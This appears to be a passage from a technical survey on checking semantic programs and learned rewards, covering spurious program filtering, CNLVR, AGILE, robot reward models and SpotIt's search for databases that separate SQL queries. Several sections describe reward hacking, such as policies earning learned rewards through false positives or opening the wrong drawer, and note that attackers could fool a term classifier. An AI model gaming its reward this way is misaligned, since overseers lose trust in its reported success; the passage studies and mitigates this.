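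H = (1/N) Σ |F_t| log₂ |F_t|,

summed over all the lists of answers that could come back. The expected information gain is log₂ N minus H, so the best tables are those that split the classes into many small groups.

The paper illustrates this with three classes and two invented worlds, based on a longer version of the athlete's table.

| Class | Real table | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the last first place (correct) | Thailand | China | Finland |
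| B: the first place with the longest time | Thailand | Germany | China |
| C: the venue one year before the last row | Thailand | China | China |

On the real table all three classes give the same answer, so the existing label cannot distinguish them. They form one group of three, and H = (3 log₂ 3)/3, or 1.58 bits. World 1 puts A and C in one group and B in another, which gives H = (2 log₂ 2 + 1 log₂ 1)/3, or 0.67 bits. World 2 separates A from B and C, which also gives 0.67 bits. With both worlds, A gives China then Finland, B gives Germany then China, and C gives China both times, so each class is alone in its group and H is 0.

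The two worlds score the same, although World 2 would have been enough by itself. Only class A gives the right answer in World 2, which is Finland, whereas both A and C give the right answer in World 1. The formula cannot take this into account because nobody knows the right answer when choosing the table.

Thirty tables give 142,506 possible sets of five, few enough for a computer to compare them all. The calculation assumes that every class is equally likely to be correct and that people make no mistakes. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) uses the same criterion and the same kind of classes, but takes the starting probabilities from a language model instead of treating all classes as equally likely. It also chooses one input at a time, so each choice can use the answers already given.

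### What five labelled tables removed

Pasupat and Liang managed to write a correct program by hand for 252 of their 300 test questions. They first ran each of these programs on the five chosen tables to simulate perfect labels. Filtering with these labels removed 98.3 per cent of the spurious programs.

Even so, a single class remained in 32.7 per cent of the questions, and three or fewer remained in 51.3 per cent. With five randomly chosen tables, the figures were 22.6 and 36.5 per cent. When several classes remained, usually one was large and the others were small and contained odd programs, so a learner that favoured the largest class would often have been right.

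The method worked less well with labels from crowd workers. It was tested on the 177 questions where at least two workers had agreed about the real table. For 11.3 per cent of these questions, no candidate program matched all the labels, so the method removed every candidate. For another 9 per cent, it removed the correct class but left others. For the rest, it removed 92.1 per cent of the spurious programs.

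The 9 per cent where only the correct class has gone are arguably worse than the 11.3 per cent where no candidates are left. A trainer can see that a question has no candidates and drop it, but in the 9 per cent the remaining candidates match every label even though they are all wrong.

Some errors were ordinary mistakes, but the method caused others. Drawing columns separately can produce tables that make no sense, such as one in the slides where Beethoven is born in 1770 and dies in 1750. People then have to guess what a question about his life means. Workers also sometimes interpreted a question differently when the table changed.

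Pasupat and Liang tried keeping any program that disagreed with at most one of the five labels. This looser rule removed every candidate in only 3 per cent of cases, but the share of spurious programs removed fell to 78 per cent. For a question with roughly the average number of spurious programs, 22,000, the looser rule leaves about 4,800, compared with 1,700 under the strict rule and 370 with perfect labels.

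Removing spurious programs had a large effect on training. In *It was the training data pruning too!*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) examined the best system of the time for answering questions about tables and were surprised to find that it mostly wrote non-spurious programs. Its developers had attributed its performance to the design of the network, but it had been trained on lists of programs that Pasupat and Liang had already filtered with invented tables. When Mudrakarta and colleagues trained the same system on the unfiltered lists, its accuracy fell from 43.3 to 36.3 per cent, and most of its improvement over the previous best system, which had scored 34.8, disappeared. They did not retune the system for the unfiltered data, but they doubted that retuning would recover much of the loss.

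That system learned from lists of acceptable programs, not by trial and error. Mudrakarta and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could use the same filter and reward only the programs that pass it.

### Lowering a program's probability instead of removing it

If one wrong label can eliminate the correct program, the simplest fix is to treat labels as evidence instead of proof. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) did this for database queries in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*. For each question, they took up to 16 candidate queries and their starting probabilities from the language model Codex. A person was then shown a small invented database and asked to pick the correct output from a list. Queries that produced a different output became less probable but were not eliminated.

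They initially assumed that a person knows the right answer 70 per cent of the time and otherwise picks an option at random. Suppose two queries start with equal probabilities, and the person chooses between their two outputs and "none of the above". The person then chooses the right output with probability 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, and each of the other options with probability 0.1. One mistaken choice lowers the correct query's probability from 50 to 11 per cent, and two right choices after that raise it to 89 per cent. Pasupat and Liang's strict rule would have permanently ruled out the correct query after the first mistake.

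Zhong and colleagues tested this with 11 university students who had never used the query language. The students picked the right output 72 per cent of the time. Yet the query ranked most probable after their answers was correct for 75 per cent of the questions, compared with 59 per cent for Codex's first choice. The database experts who had written queries for the same questions also scored 75 per cent. The students' answers alone do not explain the result, since Codex's list already contained a correct query for 88 per cent of the questions.

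One of their examples shows why the students could do this without reading code. A question asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. One candidate query returns every first name that appears among both cat owners and dog owners. The error is hard to spot in the query, but if a database contains Alice Jones, who has only a dog, and Alice Smith, who has only a cat, the answer obviously should not include Alice.

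### True-or-false sentences and four pictures

A table question can have many possible answers, so a wrong program is unlikely to produce the right one by chance. Chance successes are much more common with true-or-false sentences. The Cornell Natural Language for Visual Reasoning corpus (CNLVR) consists of such sentences, each about a picture of three boxes containing coloured shapes. A random program gives the right verdict on one picture half the time, so about 500 out of 1,000 such programs would earn the reward. Gupta and colleagues tested their consistency reward on this corpus.

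For *A Corpus of Natural Language for Visual Reasoning*, Suhr, Lewis and colleagues (2017) showed workers four pictures, A to D, and asked for one sentence that was true of A and B and false of C and D. This gave each sentence four labelled worlds. A second round of workers checked the labels and changed 8.2 per cent of them. The researchers discarded 522 of the 15,896 sentence-picture pairs, so a few sentences have fewer than four worlds, and the average in the training data is 3.92.

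In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017) rewarded a program only if it was right about all the pictures for its sentence. With four pictures, a random program has a (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 chance of passing, so about 63 of 1,000 random programs would pass. With three pictures, the chance is 1/8.

The coin toss is also the hardest case to rule out here. Suppose a program returns "true" with probability p for each picture independently. With two true and two false labels, it passes with probability p²(1 − p)², which is highest at p = 1/2. A program that returns "true" 90 per cent of the time passes less than once in a hundred attempts. One that always returns "true" never passes, though it would pass every time if all four labels were "true".

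Real programs do not return random verdicts, and Suhr and colleagues made the pictures in a way that takes advantage of this. Picture C contains the same objects as picture A, rearranged among the boxes, and D likewise rearranges the objects in B. A program that only checks which objects are present, such as "there is a black circle", therefore gives the same verdict on A and C. When the labels for A and C differ, the program must be wrong about one of them, which would not be guaranteed if the two pictures were unrelated.

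Goldman and colleagues measured how much the stricter reward helped. When they rewarded each picture separately, the trained system judged 58.2 per cent of the development pictures correctly, barely more than the 55.3 per cent from always answering "true". It was right about all the pictures for only 11.2 per cent of sentences. When the reward required every verdict for a sentence to be right, those figures rose to 85.7 and 67.4 per cent.

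Four worlds were not enough by themselves, however. More worlds can reject a wrong program but do not help the search find a correct one. When Goldman and colleagues trained a network from scratch, essentially with Guu and colleagues' method, it got only 53.2 per cent of verdicts right. The better results also required 106 sentence patterns that the researchers had matched to programs by hand.

### Replacing the labels with a vote

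Labels are the expensive part, so several groups have tried to do without them. Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, take the programs that fit a training example, run them on worlds from other examples, and treat the answer most programs give as correct. For CNLVR they use about 80 worlds whose sentences resemble the example's sentence, and discard programs that disagree with the majority too often. This raised the share of test sentences with every verdict right from 74.0 to 75.2 per cent. On WikiTableQuestions the gain was only a few tenths of a percentage point.

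In a manual check of 30 CNLVR examples, almost every program the vote removed was spurious, but it removed only 40 per cent of the spurious programs. A stricter threshold removed 82 per cent and was almost as precise, yet the system trained with it did worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that the strict threshold removed too many good programs early in training.

*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) applies a similar idea to code from language models. It groups programs that behave identically on every valid input, not just on a sample, and picks one from the largest group. This removes the risk that 30 worlds are too few to tell two programs apart. The method still assumes that correct programs agree with one another more often than wrong ones do.

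That assumption fails when a model ranks a wrong reading above the right one. Lee and colleagues report a failure on the sentence "There are 2 black blocks", where the vote favoured "at least two" over "exactly two". But Goldman and colleagues, working on the same data, say their system wrongly read "there are 2" as "exactly 2" instead of "at least 2". If a picture has three black blocks, the sentence is true under one reading and false under the other. No vote among programs can determine which reading the writer meant, so a person has to say whether the sentence is true of that picture, and people may disagree.

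### Choosing worlds or adding more of them

Adding more worlds of the same kind soon helps very little. When Pasupat and Liang increased the number of invented tables from 30 to 300, only 5 per cent of the programs moved out of their original classes. But choosing which five tables to label raised the share of questions with a single surviving class by ten percentage points, without requiring more labels.

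Some additional worlds contain no new information. The full CNLVR corpus has six versions of each picture, one for every order of the three boxes, so a sentence usually comes with 24 pictures. The order of the boxes doesn't affect whether a sentence is true, and most wrong readings ignore it too. A program that ignores the order gives the same answer on all six versions, so its chance of passing is still 1 in 16, compared with about 1 in 17 million if the 24 answers were independent coin tosses.

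Inventing more tables also cannot expose a coincidence that the procedure for making them preserves. Mudrakarta and colleagues describe a spurious program that answers the question of which country won the most gold medals by returning the country in the first row. This works because the table lists countries in descending order of gold medals. If the rule that sorted columns stay sorted covers descending order, the first row will have the most gold medals in every invented table, and the program will always be right. To expose it, somebody would have to notice the problem and shuffle the rows.

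Large databases are also a poor substitute for carefully chosen ones. In a simulation with perfect labels, Zhong and colleagues reached 91 per cent accuracy with invented databases that had about ten records in total per question. The databases that came with the dataset had 33,295 records on average and gave 86 per cent. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the small databases allowed up to three rounds of questions and the large ones only one. A single small database gave 81 per cent. But a person can work out the right answer from ten records and not from 33,000, and the answers to early questions can guide the choice of later databases.

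The same pattern appears in current code generation. *Semantic Voting* (2026) kept a pool of candidate programs fixed and changed only the inputs used to compare them. The selected program was correct for 85.9 to 86.6 per cent of tasks with just the examples from the task description, and for 88.7 to 89.4 per cent with random inputs. This rose to 96.5 to 97.9 per cent when a language model first listed the kinds of behaviour worth testing and then wrote inputs for each. Given the same inputs, the three methods of selecting a program differed by at most 1.4 points.

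However, a world chosen to separate one list of candidate programs may not expose a wrong program outside that list. Pasupat and Liang's five tables separate programs that their search had already found. If a trainer used the labels for those five tables as a reward, a learner could later write a longer, incorrect program outside that list that passes all five. Database researchers have since automated the search for a world that separates two given queries, and some trainers now run an agent's queries on hidden copies of the database. Both approaches can test programs written after the original worlds were chosen.

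## Arranging blocks: a reward learned from example end states

People have to label every extra world, and worlds chosen before training can miss what the learner does later. Taking some of the labelled states from the learner's own attempts can avoid both problems. Bahdanau and colleagues did this in 2018 with AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples). A neural network learns from pictures of finished tasks to classify whether a state satisfies an instruction, and its classification is the reward. The networks are small by today's standards, but for one of the two tasks the researchers also wrote a program that checks the instruction, which allows a rare direct comparison of the two kinds of reward.

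### What an interpreter involves

Bahdanau and colleagues give the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can be anywhere, in any orientation, with blue blocks scattered around it. A programmer has to say what all these arrangements have in common, and then do the same for every other instruction the language allows.

The best-known precedent is SHRDLU, a program that answered questions and carried out commands about toy blocks in a simulated scene. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes how SHRDLU turned phrases into code. For "a red cube which supports a pyramid", the code has five conditions: X1 is a block, X1 is red, X1 has equal dimensions, X2 is a pyramid, and X1 supports X2. Running this code on the scene finds every object that fits the phrase. The code is a semantic program, and a trainer could use it as a reward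 by giving 1 whenever it finds a matching object.

Winograd's report is more than 450 pages long, though its world contains only blocks, pyramids and a box. Small words took a lot of work to translate into code. "At most two pyramids" needs a search that fails as soon as it finds a third. "Every pyramid" becomes "there is no pyramid that the cube does not support", and for convenience Winograd let "every" cover only the pyramids the robot knows about. The program can't produce the code for "the biggest block which supports a pyramid" until it reaches the end of the phrase, because the block only has to be the biggest of those that support pyramids.

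Bahdanau and colleagues cite this work as evidence of how laborious an interpreter is to write. AGILE needs only examples of finished states.

### How AGILE trains the reward

The experiments use GridLU, a grid of five by five cells named after SHRDLU. It contains circles, triangles and squares in three colours, and an agent that can walk, pick up a block and drop it. AGILE trains two networks at once, both of which receive an image of the grid. One is the policy. The other is the reward model, which outputs D(c, s), the probability that state s satisfies instruction c. Training repeats three steps:

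1. The policy receives an instruction and acts. Each state it reaches goes into a store, paired with the instruction.
2. The reward model trains on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The positives come from a fixed collection of instructions paired with finished states, and the negatives come from the store.
3. At each time step, the policy receives a reward of 1 if D(c, s) is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

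The reward model minimises the average of −log D over the positives plus the average of −log(1 − D) over the negatives. The negatives are unlabelled states that the policy reaches, and the method assumes they do not satisfy the instruction. This assumption is nearly true at the start, when the policy moves more or less at random.

### When a good policy spoils its negatives

The assumption fails once the policy gets good at the task. More and more of its states then satisfy the instruction, but the reward model is still trained to reject them.

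A calculation for an ideal reward model shows when this starts to matter. Suppose that, for one instruction, a state makes up a share p of the positives and a share q of the negatives. The loss from that state is −p log D − q log(1 − D), which is lowest when the model's output D equals p/(p + q). The policy therefore gets a reward there only if p is greater than q. Suppose also that the collection contains 100 finished states in equal numbers, so that p = 0.01 for each. If a policy spends 60 per cent of its time in finished states, spread evenly over all 100, then q = 0.006 and D = 0.63, and it still gets the reward. If it spends the same time in only the ten states that are easiest to reach, then q = 0.06 and D = 0.14, and it gets no reward even though it has done the task correctly.

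Bahdanau and colleagues reduced the problem by ranking the candidate negatives by D and discarding those with the highest scores, which are the most likely to be finished states. Discarding three quarters of the candidates worked best. When they discarded fewer, training started faster, but performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps. When they discarded none, the reward model could not learn properly.

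### What moving negatives do to exploitation

AGILE has some protection that a fixed set of labels lacks, because its negatives change with the policy. A wrongly rewarded state does not appear among the positives, so p = 0, and an ideal reward model would give it D = 0 as soon as it appeared among the negatives. If the learner on the five-cell strip kept moving red to cell 5 for an undeserved reward, the resulting states would become negatives, and training the reward model on them would end the reward. VICE protects a robot's success classifier in the same way.

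However, discarding the top-scoring negatives weakens this protection. The policy exploits a state because it has a high score, so that state is among the first to be discarded. Suppose the policy reaches such a state a third of the way through each episode and stays there. Copies of it then make up two thirds of the stored states, and a rule that discards the top-scoring three quarters can remove them all. The network may still learn to reject the exploited state indirectly, because it resembles lower-scoring states that remain among the negatives.

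Bahdanau and colleagues warn that discarding too many candidates may remove the most informative negatives, and they recommend tuning the share discarded for each task. Tuning requires a measure of real success, which the hand-written program provided for the first task. For the second task, they mostly reused the settings from the first.

They also used the program to count the reward model's errors. In the first 20 million steps, the false positive rate was between 20 and 50 per cent, depending on how many candidates they discarded. The false negative rate stayed below 3 per cent throughout. With the best setting, the reward model's accuracy peaked at 99.5 per cent. When they discarded too few candidates, false positives increased again later in training. This is surprising, because the calculation above predicts false negatives. A network that is trained on the same finished states under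 both labels may become unable to distinguish them from nearly finished states.

### The learned reward against the program

The first task had 990 instructions, such as to put a red circle north of a blue square or to move the agent next to a triangle. The program gave a reward of 1 when the relation in the instruction held. The agent trained with AGILE eventually succeeded in 99.5 per cent of episodes, and the best agent trained on the program reward succeeded in 99.9 per cent.

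That second agent had help from an extra exercise, in which it predicted from the states just before a reward whether the reward was coming. Without the exercise, the agent trained on the program reward learned more slowly than AGILE's. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the early false positives acted as a curriculum, because the reward was easy to earn at first and became stricter as the reward model improved. False positives did great damage in Lin and colleagues' robot experiment, but there they never went away. The curriculum explanation is plausible but untested. Since the extra exercise was enough for the program-reward agent to catch up, the learned reward's advantage probably came from being easier to find early on rather than from being a better statement of the task.

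The learned reward needed many examples, while the program needed none. With 8,000 finished states, about eight per instruction, the agent succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, and it performed best with about 130,000. The examples also had to show that "above" meant immediately above, as the programmers had chosen.

The default networks also had the structure of each instruction built in. The instructions were formal expressions, and each network was a tree of small modules, one per word, arranged to match the expression. A version that read the instruction as a plain sequence of tokens reached 97.5 per cent.

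### New instructions and new combinations

When Bahdanau and colleagues left a tenth of the instructions out of training, the agent did as well on those as on the others. This was a fairly easy test, because the agent had already seen every phrase in the new instructions. The grammar has 15 ways to describe an object, such as "red circle" or just "red", and each appears in 122 of the 990 instructions, so leaving out 99 can't remove any description completely.

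Spilsbury and Ilin (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity*, ran a harder test by leaving whole combinations of colour and object out of training. A network might learn about red balls and blue keys but never about blue balls. They then scored how well it could locate the object named in an instruction, on a scale from 0 to 1. A network that combined words with images in the same way as AGILE's scored 0.983 on familiar combinations and 0.015 on new ones. A transformer scored 1.000 and 0.799. Their own design scored 0.951 on both, but it matched each word separately to an object's colour or type, which the environment supplied as separate inputs.

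AGILE's default network also had a module for each word, so it might have done better than 0.015 on this test. Still, a reward model can be almost perfect on familiar instructions yet fail on a new pair of familiar words. Winograd's code checks colour and shape with separate conditions, so it works the same way on a new combination.

### Freezing the reward model

Bahdanau and colleagues hoped that a trained reward model could be reused when the environment changed, because the goal of an instruction should change less than the steps needed to reach it. To test this, they made all red squares immovable after training. Nearly every instruction could still be carried out, for example by moving the other block to the red square. On instructions that mentioned a red square, success fell from 98 to 52 per cent. They then froze the reward model and used its rewards to train the policy in the changed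 environment, which raised success to 69.3 per cent.

That recovers a little over a third of the loss. Some of the remaining loss may be because the policy had to unlearn its earlier behaviour. But freezing the model also ends the protection that moving negatives provided. If the policy finds a state that the frozen model wrongly accepts, training won't correct the error, and the policy will keep being rewarded for reaching that state.

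### Arrangements without a reward program

In the second task, the instruction names one of nine arrangements, such as a square, a line or a snake, and may also specify a colour. Bahdanau and colleagues chose not to write a reward program for this task. They judged the final states of 200 episodes by eye and found that the agent had built the right arrangement in 58 per cent of them. It succeeded 92 per cent of the time with four blocks on the grid, but only 24 per cent with eight, four of which were another colour and in the way. In most failures it was working towards the correct shape but got stuck, which suggests a weak policy more than an exploited reward.

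However, they used the learned reward to choose the agent. They trained ten pairs of policy and reward model for each version of the task and kept the pair whose policy earned the most modelled reward. There are few other ways to choose without a program or human judgements, but this criterion also favours any policy that reaches a state its reward model wrongly accepts.

The reward model trained on 100,000 finished states, roughly 0.026 per cent of the about 390 million that would satisfy the instructions. That small share makes the generalisation look more impressive than it is. Counting position and orientation, there are 434 ways to place the nine arrangements, or 1,302 with three colours. Each of these has 299,250 versions that differ only in where the agent stands and in the colour and position of the four irrelevant blocks. The reward model therefore trained on each coloured arrangement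 about 77 times on average, and mainly had to learn to ignore the rest of the grid.

A program for this task would also have been short, since it could compare the blocks' positions with the 434 valid placements. Bahdanau and colleagues had already put the meaning into code, because they wrote a generator that produced finished states from the definitions of the shapes. They point out that in a real application, people could supply labelled images instead.

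### Learned rewards that keep changing

The later *Cooper* (2025) also updates its reward model throughout training, so that the policy, a language model, cannot keep exploiting the same flaw. AGILE assumes that the policy's outputs are wrong, but *Cooper* uses a rule-based checker to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so good answers do not end up among the negatives.

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) uses pieces from a dataset as positives and the current policy's output as negatives, as in AGILE. It adds the resulting score to the reward to discourage exploitation, and reports that training becomes less stable because the reward keeps changing.

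### Frozen reward models for robots

Many robotics researchers now use general vision-language models as rewards. These models take video frames and an instruction and return a score, often with no further training on the task. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model made for robotics. The model gave full marks to a robot that was meant to place a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel, and two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

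Some researchers set a higher threshold for success. *VLAW* (2026) found that direct yes-or-no verdicts accepted too many failed attempts, so it counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, compared with AGILE's 0.5. The higher threshold substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts, but it helps less with errors the model is confident about.

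A policy trained on such a reward can learn to earn it entirely through the reward's errors. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy for an assembly task earned more and more predicted reward through false positives but never completed the task. Measuring real success would reveal this failure.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe one that is harder to spot. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, using a frozen reward model called Robometer. Successes increased, but so did attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead. For comparison, they trained the same policy with a reward from a short program that reads how far the middle drawer is open. The table shows the changes in percentage points from the starting policy, which succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. RoboReward-8B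 is a second learned reward model.

| Reward | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Program that reads the middle drawer's position | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

On a physical robot arm, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 10.0 per cent for those trained on the program.

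The reason is in the scores Robometer gave the starting policy's attempts. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32 because most failures achieved very little. If training maximises reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, it would ideally multiply each attempt's probability by e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the overall average.

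If every attempt gets the average score for its type, the remaining failures score about 0.18. With β = 0.5, successes would then rise from 17 to 30 per cent, wrong-drawer failures would rise from 14 to 23 per cent, and other failures would fall from 69 to 47 per cent. After training, the actual figures were about 27 per cent for successes and 25 per cent for wrong-drawer failures. As with the spurious programs in SCONE, two outcomes with nearly equal rewards keep nearly the same odds relative to each other.

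A standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. When Robometer compared a random success with a random failure, it scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. When the failure was an attempt that opened the wrong drawer, that fell to 54 per cent, barely better than chance. Luo and colleagues also changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, and Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It was effectively rewarding the robot for opening a drawer, and the word specifying which drawer had little influence on the score.

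They propose running the starting policy before training, labelling its attempts, and checking whether attempts on the wrong object score higher on average than the attempts they could replace. This check predicted the outcome in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, it correctly predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube. The share of attempts that did so rose from 20 to 69 per cent.

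Their repair, in the last row of the table, puts every object that the instruction does not name back in its original place in the simulator, then re-renders the frames and scores them. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward. The repair needs no labelled attempts, but it needs a simulator and somebody to specify which object the instruction names, which is the part of the meaning that Robometer had failed to learn.

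### Learning the words and programming the rest

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) divides the work more systematically. It learns the basic terms from examples and combines them with a program called a reward machine. A reward machine has a finite set of internal states, which record progress through a task. Each transition between states has a logical condition and a reward. For "go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle", the machine changes state when "red and triangle" is true, changes again when "green and triangle" is true, and then gives a reward of 1 when "blue and triangle" is true.

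The machine is a program, but its input, a list of which terms are true at each moment, comes from a neural network. The network learns from recorded behaviour in which every moment has labels for every term, such as red, green, blue, triangle and circle. Without new labels, five terms can form 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) different logical conditions, which a machine can arrange in any order.

Li, Klassen and colleagues compared this with a network that learned to predict the rewards for whole tasks from the same recordings. That network had an advantage because it trained on the tasks used in the test. In a grid world, the agent with learned terms scored between 0.94 and 1.00 out of 1 on three tasks and matched the best known result on a fourth. The agent with the whole-task reward scored zero on three of the four tasks and −0.14 on the other, mostly because its reward model almost never predicted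 a reward.

In a robot simulation with drawers and boxes, the whole-task reward failed differently. The agent earned a high return according to its own reward model but almost nothing according to the true reward. The agent with learned terms learned to pick up three boxes in turn, although no recording showed the robot handling more than one. It also scored 0.61 out of 1 on a task that involved finding and lifting a green box. These results depended on extra rewards for progress towards each term. Without them, the agent with learned terms also scored zero.

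If the machine correctly expresses the task, errors in the reward can come only from the terms, but an error in one term affects every task that uses it. If the network mistakes a red circle for a triangle, the agent can complete the first step of the sequence by going to that circle. Repeating tasks are more vulnerable. In one of them, the robot gets a reward of 1 for every moment it holds up a red box, so it could collect that reward hundreds of times from a single position that the network wrongly classifies as "lifted". The network is also frozen after its initial training, so the agent's visits to such a position don't correct it. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem in the experiments, since true performance improved whenever the agent's own reward did.

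Li, Klassen and colleagues say that a formal language reduces the risk of reward hacking because it is unambiguous once its terms are fixed, but that the terms can be ambiguous or wrong. They also warn that an attacker could design inputs that make the network misread a term, so that the agent treats a goal as reached or a danger as avoided when it is not. However, an auditor can read the machine and trace bad behaviour to a particular condition, which is much harder with a network that scores whole instructions.

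Somebody still has to write the machine. Li, Klassen and colleagues asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, to write machines from English descriptions of the four grid-world tasks, five times per task, and checked the results by hand. GPT-4o was right every time on three tasks. The researchers' own machine for the fourth task had ten internal states and 18 transitions. GPT-4o got one transition wrong in every attempt at that task, and each error changed the reward. o3 wrote all 20 machines correctly.

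## Database queries: searching all small databases for a difference

Li, Klassen and colleagues found GPT-4o's errors by reading every reward machine it had written. That is practical for a few short programs, but a database benchmark can contain thousands of queries. For these, software can search for a database on which two queries give different results. One such search lowered the scores of ten systems that turn questions into database queries. It also exposed many mistakes in the human-written queries used as the standard.

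### Questions, queries and a stored database

A relational database stores information in tables, and people usually retrieve it with a language called SQL. For example, `SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1` returns the id from every row of table R whose id is greater than 1. A text-to-SQL system translates a question in ordinary words into a query like this, which is a semantic program.

*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023) introduced BIRD, one of the main benchmarks for these systems. It has 12,751 questions about 95 databases, from fields such as healthcare, education and hockey. Each question comes with a reference query written by a person, and many also come with a hint, such as which laboratory values count as normal. To score a system, an evaluator runs its query and the reference query on one stored database and awards a point if both return the same set of rows. The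 percentage of questions that earn a point is the system's execution accuracy.

The reference query could give an answer for any database, but this score uses its output on only one, so it has the same weakness as a check against a stored answer.

One BIRD question asks for the college of the person named Katy with a particular major. A leading system wrote a query that checked the first name but not the major, and the query passed. A database containing a Katy with a different major exposes the mistake.

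### Asking a solver for a separating database

Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, replaced the single stored database with a search for any small database on which the two queries return different rows. They call two queries Q₁ and Q₂ equivalent up to a bound K if

Q₁(D) = Q₂(D) for every database D with the given tables and columns and at most K rows in each table.

The paper's smallest example compares `SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 1` with `SELECT id FROM R WHERE id > 2`, for K = 1. The program gives table R one row with an unknown id, x, instead of actual data, and translates each query into conditions on x. The first query returns x if x > 1 and otherwise nothing, and the second does the same with x > 2. A final condition requires the two results to differ. An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that meet logical and arithmetic conditions, then looks for an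 x that satisfies all of these conditions.

| Value of x | `id > 1` returns | `id > 2` returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | nothing | nothing |
| 2 | 2 | nothing |
| 3 or more | x | x |

The only solution is x = 2, so the queries return different results on a database with a single row whose id is 2. A stored database with a million rows would not show the difference if none of the ids was 2.

The same translation works for longer queries, though the conditions become much more complicated. SpotIt builds on a tool that He, Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe in *VeriEQL*. That tool also encodes the database's rules, such as that no two patients may have the same identification number, so a separating database has to obey them. Klopfenstein and colleagues added support for text and dates, which BIRD's questions often use. SpotIt tries one row per table first, then two, and so on up to five.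 When the solver finds a separating database, SpotIt runs both queries on it in an ordinary database program to confirm that the results differ. Depending on the system under test, between 93 and 96 per cent of the databases the solver found passed this check.

### What a limit of five rows guarantees

SpotIt needs a size limit because no algorithm can decide, for every pair of SQL queries, whether they agree on all databases. Trying larger and larger databases would eventually reveal any difference, but the search would never end if the queries were equivalent.

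No algorithm can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they are equivalent. SQL can express any statement of first-order logic about the contents of the tables. Suppose one query returns a row if such a statement is true and nothing otherwise, while another query always returns nothing. The two are equivalent exactly when no database makes the statement true, and the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can determine this for every statement. Some tools can prove equivalence for databases of any size, but Klopfenstein and colleagues note that these tools typically handle only a limited part of SQL and cannot produce a database on which two queries give different results.

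If the solver finishes its search up to five rows and finds nothing, no database with at most five rows per table separates the queries, but a larger one still might. Suppose one query lists customers with more than five orders and the other lists customers with more than six. When the orders table has at most five rows, both lists are empty, so the queries are equivalent up to that bound. A database in which some customer has exactly six orders separates them.

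Such cases seem to be uncommon in BIRD. Klopfenstein and colleagues varied the limit from one row to seven for one system's queries. Raising the limit from one row to two exposed many more differences, but raising it beyond three exposed very few more.

Even within the limit, SpotIt cannot detect some differences. It follows BIRD's rule of comparing sets of rows, so two queries that return the same rows in a different order count as equivalent, even if the question asked for a sorted list. It also ignores how many times a row is repeated. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar tool that lets developers choose whether repeated rows should matter.

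### Ten systems on BIRD

Klopfenstein and colleagues obtained the queries that ten leading systems had written for 1,533 questions in BIRD's development set. They ran the official test first and searched for differences only where a query had passed, so scores could fall but not rise. When they found a database on which one system's query and the reference returned different results, they also tried it on the other nine systems' queries for the same question.

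The table shows the six systems that scored highest on the official test, with their ranks in brackets.

| System | Official test, % | After the search, % | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-32B | 71.32 (1) | 57.82 (4) | 13.5 |
| GENA-2 | 70.53 (2) | 59.13 (1) | 11.4 |
| ALPHA | 69.36 (3) | 55.02 (6) | 14.3 |
| GENA-1 | 69.23 (4) | 59.00 (2) | 10.2 |
| CSC-7B | 69.17 (5) | 57.95 (3) | 11.2 |
| RSL | 67.67 (6) | 55.80 (5) | 11.9 |

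The other four systems lost between 11.3 and 12.8 points and kept their places. For CSC-32B, the search found differences between 207 of its queries and their references, nearly a fifth of the queries that had passed. CSC-32B fell from first place to fourth, but finished only two questions behind the system in third.

When the search found a separating database, it took less than four seconds on average for every system. The solver could not handle 3 to 6 per cent of each system's passing queries, about 56 of them for CSC-32B. SpotIt could test these queries, and any on which the solver ran out of time, only on the databases that separated other systems' queries from the same reference. These queries kept their points if none of those databases revealed a difference.

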